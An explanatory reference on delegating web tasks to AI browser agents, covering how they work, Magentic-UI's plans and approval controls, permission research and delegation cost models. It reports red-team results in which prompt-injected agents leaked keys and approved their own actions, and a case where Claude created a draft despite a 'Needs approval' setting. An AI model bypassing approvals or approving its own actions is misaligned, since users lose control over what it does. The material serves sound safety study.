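# Delegating Web Tasks to AI Agents: Human Planning, Oversight and the Effects on Knowledge Work

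## What a web agent is and what it means to delegate to one

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating websites for a person. It reads pages, clicks, fills in forms and reports back. Researchers also call these systems browser agents, GUI agents (for graphical user interface, the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen) and computer-use agents, though a computer-use agent may control a whole computer. In 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity offered web agents for errands such as booking travel and office chores such as copying customer details into a company database.

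Delegating a task means letting someone or something else carry it out while remaining responsible for the result. An employee who lets an agent fill in an order form is still responsible for the numbers it enters. Most research on web agents and their users concerns this arrangement: how users set the goal, when they can step in, whether they notice mistakes, and whether they end up better off than if they had done the task themselves.

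### How an agent works

A typical web agent consists of a language model that can interpret images and an ordinary program that controls a browser. The model never touches the website. It receives a picture of the situation and returns a proposed action, which the program then carries out. In Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Gemini models, the cycle has four steps:

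1. The program sends the model the person's request and a screenshot of the current screen.
2. The model returns an action, such as a click, a scroll or a keystroke, with a short note of its purpose. A safety system may label the action as allowed, as needing the user's confirmation, or as blocked.
3. If the label or the user permits it, the program performs the action in the browser.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the cycle resumes at step 2.

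In Google's sample response from a flight search, the model proposes a click at position 450, 120, with the note "Click the search box to type the destination." The numbers refer to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, so in a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the program clicks 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. It then waits for the page to load, takes a screenshot and requests the next action from the model. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* also lists a history of recent actions among the model's inputs. Without that history, the model would have no record of which of several sites it had already visited.

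Other agents read the page's underlying code, which lists buttons and fields as text, and some combine the code with screenshots, but the cycle is the same. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the company's first web agent, divides the cycle into perception, reasoning and action. During reasoning, the model writes out its next steps based on current and earlier screenshots.

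The cycle can end when the model classifies the task as complete, or pause when the next step requires something from the person. The person can also stop it. Microsoft's *Computer use*, another developer guide, describes a loop that repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the developer decides to stop. The basic cycle has no independent check that the task is complete. The model determines this from the last screenshot, so an agent that has misread a page can stop in the same way as one that has read it correctly.

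### Chatbots and scripts

A chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to decide whether to act on it, while a web agent can navigate and click through websites itself. OpenAI's Atlas browser, since closed, had both in one window. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the sidebar could explain a page, extract details or draft text, but a user who wanted it to navigate and click had to switch to Agent mode. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because a web agent may already have typed a wrong price into a company's records, while a wrong price in a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody uses it.

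Long before language models, offices automated websites with scripts, which are fixed sequences of clicks and keystrokes written for a particular site. A script breaks when the site changes its layout or an unexpected dialog box appears, as the newsletter article *The Evolution of Computer-Using Agents* points out. An agent looks at the page again before each step, so it may find a button that has moved. It also works on sites that offer no API (a direct connection through which one program can use another). A direct connection is usually better where one exists. OpenAI's help page for its current web agent, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, recommends connected apps over the browser for tasks they support.

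This flexibility makes an agent less predictable than a script. When OpenAI launched its first agent in January 2025, it published a few trials in which the agent had to find a London concert hall for 150 people on a given day. The agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's search filters, and in 3 of 10 when it did not. A script run ten times on an unchanged site would normally succeed every time or fail every time, and the phrasing of a request would not affect it. The trials are weak evidence of success rates today, because OpenAI made only ten attempts per wording, picked them to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, and has long since replaced the model.

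### One task, and the points at which a person can intervene

A purchasing clerk who needs 40 office chairs might ask an agent to compare three suppliers' prices and enter the chosen offer in the company's purchasing system. AI companies advertise their products for similar tasks. *New ways to navigate the AI era* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) presents two features of Google's Chrome browser. Saved prompts can be used for jobs such as comparing vendor prices across tabs, and the web agent "auto browse" can create a record in a company's customer database from a document. OpenAI's examples for its cloud browser include requesting quotes from businesses, reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software.

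For the clerk's task, the agent opens the first supplier's site, finds the search box, types the name of the chair, reads the price and moves on to the second site. One of the sites may block it, since some websites refuse automated visitors even when the same page opens normally in a person's own browser. After the third site, the agent opens the purchasing system, fills in the supplier, quantity and price, and reports that it has finished, having repeated the cycle for every click.

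In co-planning, the clerk and the agent agree on the steps before the agent starts. During the run, the agent may pause with an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse a proposed action. She or her employer can also set a standing rule in advance that allows a type of action, requires the agent to ask first, or forbids it. Under automated review, a second model decides whether an action may proceed or must go to her. In a takeover, she operates the browser herself mid-task, perhaps to sign in, and then hands it back. The agent leaves a trace, a record of what it did and why, which includes its steps, explanations, screenshots and sources. In the final check, she examines the result after the agent has finished. Overreliance means accepting an output or an action that is wrong. Researchers can test the agent's side of these exchanges cheaply with a simulated user, a language model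 that plays the clerk's part.

A user who delegates a task to a web agent can also give it access to her accounts. A new colleague would get a separate login for the purchasing system, perhaps with a spending limit. The browser agent in Microsoft's Cowork has exactly the same access to websites as its user, so if her account can place orders, the agent can reach the order button too. OpenAI's cloud browser starts without access to any of her accounts, but once she signs in to a site, it stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires.

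She remains answerable for the result, and the vendors' own advice assumes this. Google recommends close supervision for important tasks and advises against using its tool where serious errors cannot be corrected. OpenAI tells users to check the result and its sources before relying on it. An opinion piece of October 2026 in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal compares the agent to an intern, fast and tireless but "with no instinct for when something smells wrong". The comparison is sensible up to a point, but an intern, unlike an agent, can take some of the blame. For shopping, the piece proposes that the agent fill the cart and the person press pay.

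### Four kinds of failure

The agent can misread the goal. The clerk asked for the best offer, meaning the lowest total for 40 chairs delivered by the end of the month, but the agent compared unit prices and ignored delivery. Every figure in its table is correct, but the table does not identify the offer she wanted. In *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for an earlier product, OpenAI advised against the requests most open to misreading, such as "Check my email and handle everything."

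An agent can also understand the goal and still take a wrong step. It may copy the price of a chair without armrests, type 4 instead of 40, or pick the wrong supplier from a list of similar names. OpenAI's 2025 launch announcement described such mistakes as ranging in severity from a typo in an email, to buying the wrong item, to permanently deleting an important document.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the person asked for. For example, the clerk wanted the offer entered in the system, but the agent also submitted the order, or opened a customer account with the supplier and accepted its terms. The agent may carry out each step competently and still overreach, so developers test for overreach separately. Anthropic checks every action in its browser tools by comparing what its model Claude is doing with what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop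 app* describes a review before each use of a tool that a website provides, meant to stop actions that do not match the request.

Prompt injection is text placed in a web page that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Anthropic expects its safeguards to reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

OpenAI's announcement grouped most of these failures under "model mistakes", meaning any action that the user did not intend and that causes harm. That label is too broad for a study of oversight, because the failures differ in how and when the user can catch them. The clerk can find a mistyped quantity by comparing the form with her request. If the agent misreads her goal, the result may still look correct, and she will notice the error only if she remembers what she meant and checks whether the table reflects it. If the agent has already sent an order, even a careful final check comes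 too late to prevent the mistake.

### From Project Mariner to auto browse

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented the research prototype Project Mariner as a Chrome extension in December 2024. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, at first to subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. Neither exists any more. Google closed Mariner in May 2026 and moved many of its features into the Gemini API and other products, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). OpenAI built Operator's core functions into a new product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent release notes* (2025). It withdrew ChatGPT agent in August 2026.

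Meanwhile, two companies built whole browsers around the agent. The AI search company Perplexity released Comet in summer 2025, and OpenAI released Atlas for Mac computers that October. In May 2026, Comet accounted for roughly 47 percent of agents' web traffic and Atlas for 20.3 percent, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*, which cites data published by the security vendor HUMAN Security. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, as OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains.

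Comet still exists, but its control of the browser has used paid credits since September 2026 (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). In late November, users filed a class action in California alleging that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even when they have switched off access to their browsing history (Engadget, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

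Google built its agent, auto browse, into Chrome, a browser that people already had. It reached paying consumers early in 2026. On 22 April, companies in the United States that use Google Workspace, Google's package of office software, could switch it on too, "with checkpoints along the way" (Kim, 2026, *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next ‘26*). McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on 4 December that Google had extended auto browse to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India.

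OpenAI's current agent is ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as able to work on a project for hours. It uses the cloud browser for websites and can keep working after the user has closed her computer. Agents that run more or less permanently followed in the autumn: OpenAI's Dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet and Perplexity's Teammates. According to Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, a user gives each Teammate a role, a standing brief and rules for when to involve her.

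So studies of Operator or Mariner concern tools that nobody can use now. Their success figures are probably out of date, though their observations of users may be less so. The newer products also change what there is to observe, because a user whose agent works in the background after she has left no longer watches it click. Her oversight depends on when the agent pauses and what she looks at afterwards.

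### Knowledge work, and two separate questions

Knowledge work is work whose materials and products are mainly information. People who do it find things out, compare, judge, write and record. The chair order is a small example that involves both handling, such as opening pages and copying figures, and judgement, such as deciding whether faster delivery is worth another 300 euros. The clerk means to delegate the handling, but unless she has decided what "best" means, she also delegates some of the judgement, because the agent must choose a supplier to fill in the form.

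One question is whether oversight catches errors, for example whether and when the clerk notices that the agent has compared the wrong prices. The other is whether delegation improves the work by getting orders through faster or with better results, and how that affects her job. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. The clerk could catch every error by visiting all three sites again herself, but she would save no time. If she approved every result without checking, she could handle twice as many orders, and the company might still benefit if mistakes are rare and chairs are easy to return.

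Predictions about the second question conflict. Still and Berschadski promise that auto browse "frees up your teams to focus on high-value strategic work". The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reporting on the same launch, expected more work, because a manager who knows that an agent enters the customer data will probably give each employee more customers. Neither offered measurements. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare people who delegate with people who do the same work without an agent, and then examine what employers do with any time saved.

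## System designs: where a person plans, approves, takes over and checks

A person can correct an agent only where the software shows what is happening and lets them act on it. Commercial vendors publish little about how their products decide when to stop and ask. Microsoft's Magentic-UI is an exception because its code is open. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's plan format, its control loop and the wording of the prompt used to decide which clicks need approval.

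Microsoft has already replaced Magentic-UI, a research prototype, with a successor. The front page of the project's code repository, Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, now presents the successor, and the original is on a separate branch. The original is still worth examining because it combines nearly every control that designers have proposed for web agents. Its documentation can show which controls exist, such as a pause button, but not whether people use them at the right moment.

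### From request to accepted plan

Magentic-UI consists of several language-model agents. The lead agent, the Orchestrator, talks to the user, writes the plan and assigns steps to the other agents. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs small programs, and FileSurfer finds and reads files. The Orchestrator can also assign steps to the user.

The Orchestrator answers a simple question, such as a request for synonyms, straight away. If a request is too vague to plan, like "book a flight", it asks for the missing details, such as the date. Otherwise it writes a plan, searching the web first if necessary. Asking for details works best when the model can recognise what is missing. "Find the best offer for 40 chairs" looks complete, so the Orchestrator may never ask whether "best" includes delivery.

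A plan is a list of steps, each with an agent's name, a title and some details. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer use. The WebSurfer agent searches an online archive and gathers the papers' details, then the Coder agent writes them to a file with columns for title, authors, date, abstract and link.

The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps in the plan herself. She can also type a comment and have the Orchestrator revise the plan, or ask for a new one. She reviews each revision, and the agents start work only after she presses "Accept Plan" or types her acceptance.

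The designers expected this early effort to be worthwhile. A user who sees the plan may notice a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours acting on it. She may also know something that the agent doesn't. For example, the agent might plan to search Amazon for a laptop charger when she knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. She may be better at planning in her own field, and after agreeing to the steps, she may not need to watch the run so closely. These were hypotheses, and the last one carries a risk, because a user who relaxes after reading the plan will miss whatever the agent does outside it.

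### Why the plan is in plain language

Magentic-UI's plans use ordinary sentences, which the clerk can read and edit, and the Orchestrator works from the same sentences. A plan written as a computer program would be more exact. It could multiply each unit price by 40, add delivery, drop any supplier that cannot deliver by the end of the month, and choose the lowest total. It could also include an alternative in case a site is down and run the three searches at once. But the clerk would have to read code to check it.

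The format limits flexibility because it allows only a straight sequence, without branches or parallel steps. Sentences also leave more room for interpretation than formulas do. Suppose one supplier charges 89 euros a chair plus 400 euros for delivery, while another charges 95 euros with free delivery. For 40 chairs, the first supplier's total is higher, at 3,960 euros against 3,800, even though its chairs are cheaper. An agent following the step "compare the suppliers' prices" could justify choosing either supplier.

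The agent can also do things that the accepted plan doesn't list. WebSurfer can take several actions within one step, and after an error it can try another route without going back to the Orchestrator. The designers often saw agents do more in a step than its description called for. On three of the four sets of test tasks they used, the median plan had only two steps, so one step can cover many clicks. More detailed plans would leave less to the agent's discretion but take longer to read. For future versions, Mozannar and colleagues suggest nested plans, or marking the steps that need the user's attention.

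### How the plan runs

After the user accepts the plan, the Orchestrator repeats a short loop:

1. It fills in a "progress ledger", which records whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs replacing, which agent should act next and what that agent should do.
2. If the plan no longer works, perhaps because a website is unreachable, it writes a new one and asks the user to accept it.
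3. If the step is complete, it moves to the next. After the last step, it writes the final answer.
4. If work remains, it sends the instruction to the chosen agent, waits for the result and returns to the ledger.

An ordinary web agent's cycle of taking a screenshot and then clicking runs inside the fourth stage. WebSurfer might click and scroll a dozen times before the Orchestrator checks the ledger again.

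The software fixes the order of these stages, but a language model fills in the ledger. If the model wrongly records that WebSurfer has checked all three suppliers, the loop continues to the next step without any input from the clerk. She gets a new plan to approve only when the model detects that the old one has failed.

The Orchestrator can also interrupt the user to ask a question or request help. Each team member, including the user, has a short text description. According to the user's description, the Orchestrator should turn to her for clarification or when it is stuck, after the other agents have done their best. The designers chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. Even rare questions may be useful, since Magentic-UI solved more tasks when it could consult a simulated user than when it worked alone.

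### Which actions need approval

A filter that Microsoft calls an action guard checks each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. The developer labels each type of action in advance according to whether it is irreversible. Uploading a file counts as always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges each case.

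A person or a system has to judge what a click will do, because the type of action reveals little about its effect. A click can open a menu or buy 40 chairs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a click means little in itself but can be dangerous if it confirms a deletion.

The judge receives the proposed action and the task history. Its prompt contains four questions. Could the action affect the user's safety or security? Would it be hard to undo? Does it affect privacy, data integrity or an important system setting? Could it affect other people or organisations? If any answer is yes or uncertain, the user must decide. The prompt lists submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing sensitive information as actions that need approval. An ordinary web search doesn't need approval.

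The examples in the prompt are less clear about files. Code that creates files without approval should go to the user, but creating or opening files is also listed among the actions that need no approval. People could probably resolve most such cases with common sense, but a model may handle them differently from one run to the next.

A more important limit is that all four questions are about an action's consequences, not whether it is the right action. If WebSurfer searches for the wrong chair, the search goes ahead because it is harmless. If it types 4 instead of 40 into a form, the judge may let it through because the number isn't sensitive. The prompt should appear when the agent is about to submit the form, but the clerk then has to find the mistake herself.

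She can ask for more prompts, though few people would want to approve every step of ordering chairs. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can set the system to request permission for every action, down to each button click, and must then press "Accept" or "Deny" each time.

### Allowed sites and takeover

The user can give WebSurfer a list of websites that it may visit freely. To visit any other site, it must show her the exact address, the page title and its reason, and wait for approval. The action guard still limits what the agent does on listed sites, so placing an order on a supplier's site needs approval even if the site is on the list.

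The user can take control from the agent at any moment by pressing "Pause" or clicking inside the displayed browser. She might do this to pass a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors), enter payment details or choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. While she is in control, the interface reminds her to tell the agent about any changes. If she didn't, the agent would resume with a plan based on an earlier state of the page.

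Magentic-UI runs its browser in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, without the user's passwords or open sessions. The agent starts signed out, so it cannot misuse an account, but it also cannot do much in a company's purchasing system. The clerk could take over and sign in, but Mozannar and colleagues advise against logging in to websites through the agent. They also warn that Magentic-UI sends screenshots, including whatever the user has entered on the page, to the company that runs the language model, so taking over does not keep what the clerk types private.

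### Saved plans, parallel tasks and the final check

When a task is finished, the user can ask Magentic-UI to learn a plan from it. A language model uses the full record of the task, including her comments, to write a shorter plan that keeps details such as addresses and the names of buttons. She can edit this plan, run it again or attach it to a similar request. In preliminary tests by Microsoft Research, retrieving a saved plan was about three times as fast as generating a new one. She can still change a retrieved plan before accepting it, but she will probably check it less carefully if it has worked before.

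Magentic-UI can also work on several tasks at once. A red mark beside a task means it needs the user, a spinning circle means the agent is working, and a green tick means an answer is ready. The designers believe that parallel work could make even imperfect agents worthwhile, since a person can finish several half-completed tasks. They name human attention as the main constraint. The user can safely leave an agent waiting at a red mark, but has no prompt to check on one that makes a mistake while the circle is spinning.

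At the end, the user receives a written answer, any files the agents produced, and useful links. The trace groups the agents' actions under the steps of the plan, and she can open each group to see the details. She can also ask follow-up questions. If a question requires new action, the Orchestrator writes another plan and asks her to accept it. The designers found that users often had to see how the agent arrived at its final answer to tell whether the task had succeeded.

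The successor keeps the approvals and takeovers but plans differently. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, which announces the 2026 version, explains that the new system plans step by step so that it can change course more easily on long tasks. This suits websites, which seldom behave as expected, but it gives the user less of a plan to inspect beforehand. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, a short project page, still lists co-planning as a feature, along with "Sentinel Steps" for tasks that require long monitoring.

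MagenticLite also pauses differently, because its browsing model, Fara1.5, learned in training to recognise "critical points" such as payments, logins and irreversible submissions. After using an earlier model, Microsoft Research sensibly adjusted these triggers so that they would no longer interrupt useful work such as filling in forms. Since the same model chooses a browser action and helps to decide whether to pause for it, one misreading of the page could affect both decisions.

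### Rules in software and instructions to a model

The software enforces some of these controls, while others are only instructions in a prompt. Magentic-UI's program pauses before every file upload, regardless of how the model assesses the situation, because the developer labelled uploads "always irreversible". The instruction to consult the user only after the other agents have tried their best is in a prompt. The model will usually follow it, but the program doesn't enforce it.

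*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can move such decisions out of the model. The model still decides what to propose, but the surrounding software turns the proposal into a structured command, checks it against the current permissions, and rejects it if it doesn't comply.

Microsoft tried 24 attacks and risky requests on Magentic-UI, and the results show that isolation can protect users even after they approve a bad request or the agent agrees to one. In one test, the agent was asked to read a private key, a file that can unlock other computers. It asked for permission first. If the tester approved, it tried to read the key and failed, because the container held no such file. In another test, the agent printed the system's settings as requested, but the container kept no passwords there.

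None of the 24 attempted attacks succeeded with the normal settings. When the team switched the protections off, prompt injections caused the agent to leak private keys, search email for one-time codes, and log in to its own control page to approve its own actions. An approval button is therefore no safeguard if the agent can press it. The developers devised the scenarios themselves, so the results don't measure how often attacks would succeed in real use, but they do show that the model did not reliably resist attacks without the protections.

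Software can enforce a rule only if it can detect when the rule applies. A program can easily block a web address, but "Never place an order" is harder to enforce because the program may register only a click at certain coordinates. It then needs a model to interpret the button, so the rule still depends on the model. The company could avoid this problem by giving the agent a purchasing account that cannot submit orders. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. They count limited permissions and isolation among the controls to set at deployment, and plan previews, confirmations and takeovers among those that operate during the task.

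### Approval of each action, automated review and standing rules

Magentic-UI combines the three main ways of deciding whether an agent may act. The user approves each upload, a second model reviews clicks, and a standing rule lists the allowed sites.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary by user. They recorded how the user expresses her wishes, how the system turns them into rules, and how it enforces those rules. Twelve of the 21 enforce permissions deterministically, meaning the same action under the same rule always gets the same verdict. Three of these twelve do so partly by asking the user during the task. IsolateGPT and GAAP keep her answer as a rule for later requests, while PRUDENTIA asks her again with every request.

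Approving each action gives the user the most direct control but takes the most attention. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts granted more access than they should have. Automated review saves the user that effort, but the reviewer is another language model, so its decisions can differ between similar cases, and attackers can adapt their methods to get past it.

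Standing rules look like the best compromise, because the user decides once and software can apply the decision many times, but they are hard to write. A menu with "always", "once" and "never" is easy to use but too coarse for a rule such as "enter offers under 4,000 euros". A formal language could express that rule, but the clerk would have to learn it. Six of the 21 proposals let users write permissions in ordinary sentences, and in four of those a model translates the sentences into internal rules. If the translation is wrong, the software will consistently enforce the wrong rule.

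In five other proposals, the system predicts suitable permissions from the user's request or from the state of the task, so she doesn't have to write rules. For the chair order, such a system might allow the agent to read suppliers' sites and write to the purchasing form, but forbid it to send email. That would prevent a good deal of overreach without adding work for the clerk. But a model that misinterprets her request may also predict the wrong permissions.

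Michael and Roesner looked for a system that combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement, and concluded that none fully does. That may be slightly too strong, since their own lists place one system, FORGE, under all three headings, but the combination is rare. A clerk who lets an agent place orders during a busy week may not want it to keep that permission afterwards, yet only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. Two of those six allow it only between sessions.

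### What commercial agents ask the user to do

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in late May and early June 2026. They set permissions, gave the agents small tasks such as drafting an email, and then tried to withdraw the permissions. Only ChatGPT's agent mode operated websites in a browser, but the others show how the same companies handle approval in agents that don't.

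| Agent | What it could act on | How it handled permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Websites in a remote browser | No permission settings, and no chance for the user to approve or refuse actions |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Connected services such as Gmail | Asked before every action that required permission; users could not approve in advance |
| Claude chatbot | Connected services such as Gmail | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission |
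| Claude Cowork | Files in folders chosen by the user | Asked for access, which users could not withdraw within the same session |
| Codex | Files in folders chosen by the user | Asked by default; users could switch on automated review for a whole session |

In chat mode, ChatGPT needed explicit approval to use Gmail, but in agent mode it could open Gmail in the remote browser without asking. The clerk's risk depends on what happens to her mailbox, whether the agent reaches it through a direct connection or a web page. This shows that a company can require approval for one route to an account but not for another. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode, so we can't infer from this how its current web agent behaves.

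The researchers set Claude to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the prompt, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the product works. The log is better evidence, and the researchers reproduced the result on at least three occasions in June and July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen "Needs approval" could turn off this hidden review of whether a request needs approval only by blocking the tool.

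Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a computer, did not fully withdraw permissions. New sessions started without the old permissions, but reopened sessions still had them. Codex was more transparent about automated review, which was off until the user turned it on. Users could not limit it to one tool, so anyone who wanted it for reading files had to accept it for everything else in that session.

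Automated review can also make an agent stricter. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email that resembled a prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. All five products are closed, so the researchers could observe only their behaviour, and they ran too few small tasks to measure how often each pattern occurs. Still, they saw that the products tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to a model the user could barely control.

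According to their documentation, the vendors give users different jobs. OpenAI leaves signing in to the user, while Google's system can ask the user to confirm an action, depending on its safety label. Anthropic checks each action against the user's request, while the judge in Microsoft's Magentic-UI looks for serious consequences. Anthropic's check is better suited to catching a harmless-looking action that nobody requested, and Microsoft's to catching a purchase that the user requested but might want to review first.

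### The chair order, checkpoint by checkpoint

Suppose the clerk asks the original Magentic-UI to find the best offer for her chair order from three suppliers and enter it in the purchasing system. If the Orchestrator asks what "best" means, she can answer in a sentence. If it doesn't ask, her next chance to clarify is when she reviews the plan, which might tell WebSurfer to compare prices, choose the cheapest offer and fill in the purchasing form.

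The goal is easiest to correct at this stage, because nothing has happened outside the conversation apart from any web searches for the plan. She can replace "cheapest offer" with "lowest total for 40 chairs, including delivery by the end of the month", and add a step that tells the agent to stop before submitting anything. However, her request has already gone to the company that runs the model, so if it mentioned a confidential budget, editing the plan will not undo that disclosure.

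After she accepts, WebSurfer visits the suppliers. She can still add a fourth supplier, change the criterion or stop the task. She can also refuse to let the agent visit a site that is not on her list. She cannot undo earlier visits, and the suppliers' servers may have recorded them, but this hardly matters for ordinary price searches. A request for a quote matters more because it sends her company's details to a salesperson, and she cannot take them back. The action guard should stop the agent and ask for her approval before it submits such a request.

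Next, the agent reaches the login page of the purchasing system. She can take over and sign in, which the designers advise against, or save the comparison and enter the offer herself. Entering it herself takes a few extra minutes but keeps the agent out of the system. If she signs in and hands back control, the agent can do whatever her account allows. She can end that access later by signing out, but she can't take back the screenshots the agent has already sent.

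While the agent fills in the form, she can pause it and correct the supplier, the quantity or the price. Her instruction to stop before submitting is a second safeguard, but the model might not follow it. The action guard is a third, provided the judge recognises that the "Submit" button files the order. A button marked "Continue" might be harder to judge, especially if it files the order without showing another page first.

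The approval prompt before submission is her last chance to correct a mistake before it has consequences. "Accept" and "Deny" apply to the click, so the prompt helps her only if she looks at the form behind it. If she sees 4 chairs where there should be 40, she can refuse, take over and change the number. If she sees the right quantity and a plausible price, she may approve an offer that left out delivery, because the form doesn't show the missing 400 euros. The page can also change after she approves, which Chen and colleagues describe as a gap between the moment of checking and the moment of use. If the price updated in those seconds, she would have approved a price she never saw.

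After the click, her options depend on the purchasing system. If it has stored a draft, she can probably edit it. If it has sent the order to the supplier, pausing the agent won't help, and she needs the supplier's agreement to cancel. In the final check, she could still discover that the agent compared 89 euros with 95 and never looked at delivery, by reading the trace and opening the links. That would help her decide whether to call the supplier.

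If she skips this check and saves the plan for next time, the agent may repeat the mistake. It could return to the same three pages and compare the same unit prices, this time without the false starts that might have made her suspicious. She can still correct the comparison if she reads the plan before accepting it again.

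## Theory: when delegation and checking are worth their cost

Every checkpoint in the chair order takes the clerk time, and she could instead do the job herself. Delegation saves time only if the time she spends delegating and checking, plus the time she can expect to lose to the agent's mistakes, is less than the job would take her.

### A simple cost test

The following test is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It counts everything in minutes. Delegate if

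s + v + (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × L] < H

- H is the time to do the task oneself.
- s is the time to specify the task for the agent.
- v is the time to check the result.
- p is the chance that the agent is right.
- d is the chance that the check catches an error.
- r is the time to repair an error after catching it.
- L is the cost of a missed error.

The clerk spends s and v on every order. The bracketed term is the average loss from an error, so it is weighted by the agent's error rate.

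Suppose the order would take her 40 minutes by hand. If she delegates it, she needs 4 minutes to specify it and 6 to check it. The agent is right 80 percent of the time, and her check catches 70 percent of errors. A caught error takes 20 minutes to repair and a missed one loses her 60 minutes, so the average error takes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes. One order in five has an error, which adds an average of 6.4 minutes to her 10. Delegation therefore takes 16.4 minutes on average, so she should delegate.

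Now suppose the chairs are made to order and can't be returned, so a missed error loses her 1,000 minutes, about two working days. With an agent that is right 80 percent of the time, delegation takes 72.8 minutes on average, including that possible loss, so she should do the job herself. With an agent that is right 95 percent of the time, the average drops to 25.7 minutes and delegation is worthwhile. Delegating to the 80 percent agent is worthwhile only if a missed error loses her less than about 453 minutes.

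By the same arithmetic, the check is worth making if v is less than (1 − p) × d × (L − r), the average loss it prevents. When a missed error loses her 60 minutes, the check takes 6 minutes and saves 5.6 on average, so she would do slightly better without it. When a missed error loses her 1,000 minutes, the check saves 137 on average. Even with the 95 percent agent, unchecked delegation would then take an average of 54 minutes, more than doing the job by hand, so the better agent is worth using for the made-to-order chairs only because she checks its work.

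The test does not count the time lost if the clerk raises a false alarm and redoes a correct order. If she did this for a tenth of the correct orders, at 20 minutes each, the average would rise by 1.6 minutes. The test also assumes that she makes no mistakes herself. If 5 percent of her own orders contained an error that wasted 1,000 minutes, working by hand would average 90 minutes per order, and delegating to the weaker agent, at 72.8 minutes, would be better.

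The effect of lost skill is harder to estimate because it appears later, when she has to do or judge an order after months without practice. The test also gives every error the same chance of detection, although a missing delivery charge is harder to see than a quantity of 4. The experiments on checking finished work address how often people catch errors. An average of 25.7 minutes may not reassure a small firm that cannot afford even one wrong order.

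### When the worker's choice hurts the employer

The cost test assumes that the person who decides also bears the loss. But an office clerk who skips the check saves herself 6 minutes, while her employer pays for most of the unwanted chairs. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*.

In the model, a worker decides whether to delegate a single task to the AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. Workers differ in two abilities. Verification reliability is how well a worker detects and corrects the AI's errors with a given amount of effort. Execution efficiency is how little effort she needs to do the task by hand. A separate parameter sets how often she gets it right by hand.

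If she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch and may get it wrong too. The chance of success after delegation is the chance that the AI is right, plus the chance that it is wrong, she notices, and her own attempt succeeds. Her payoff is her benefit from success, minus her loss from failure, minus her effort. The employer's payoff is its own benefit from success, minus its own loss from failure, minus only a share of her effort.

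The worker chooses whatever gives her the highest payoff. Since that payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the probability of delegating, she does best by delegating always or never. Huang and colleagues derive three kinds of behaviour:

- She works by hand if she is efficient at the task and poor at verification.
- She delegates without checking if she is inefficient and poor at verification.
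- In all other cases, she delegates and checks.

A slight change in ability can move a worker from one behaviour to another. If she was just efficient enough to do orders by hand and becomes a little slower, she may stop looking at them altogether.

In the model, "worker quality" means the employer's payoff from the action the worker chooses. The name is unfortunate, since the payoff depends on her incentives and on the AI as much as on her. To compare worker quality with and without AI, Huang and colleagues assume that the employer has more at stake in success than the worker, once the worker's stake is weighted by the share of her effort that the employer bears. They also assume that better verifiers catch at least as many errors as worse ones when both choose their own effort. Under these assumptions, each level of execution efficiency has a threshold of verification reliability. Quality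 rises if the worker is above the threshold and falls if she is below it but delegates anyway. It stays the same if she keeps working by hand or is exactly at the threshold.

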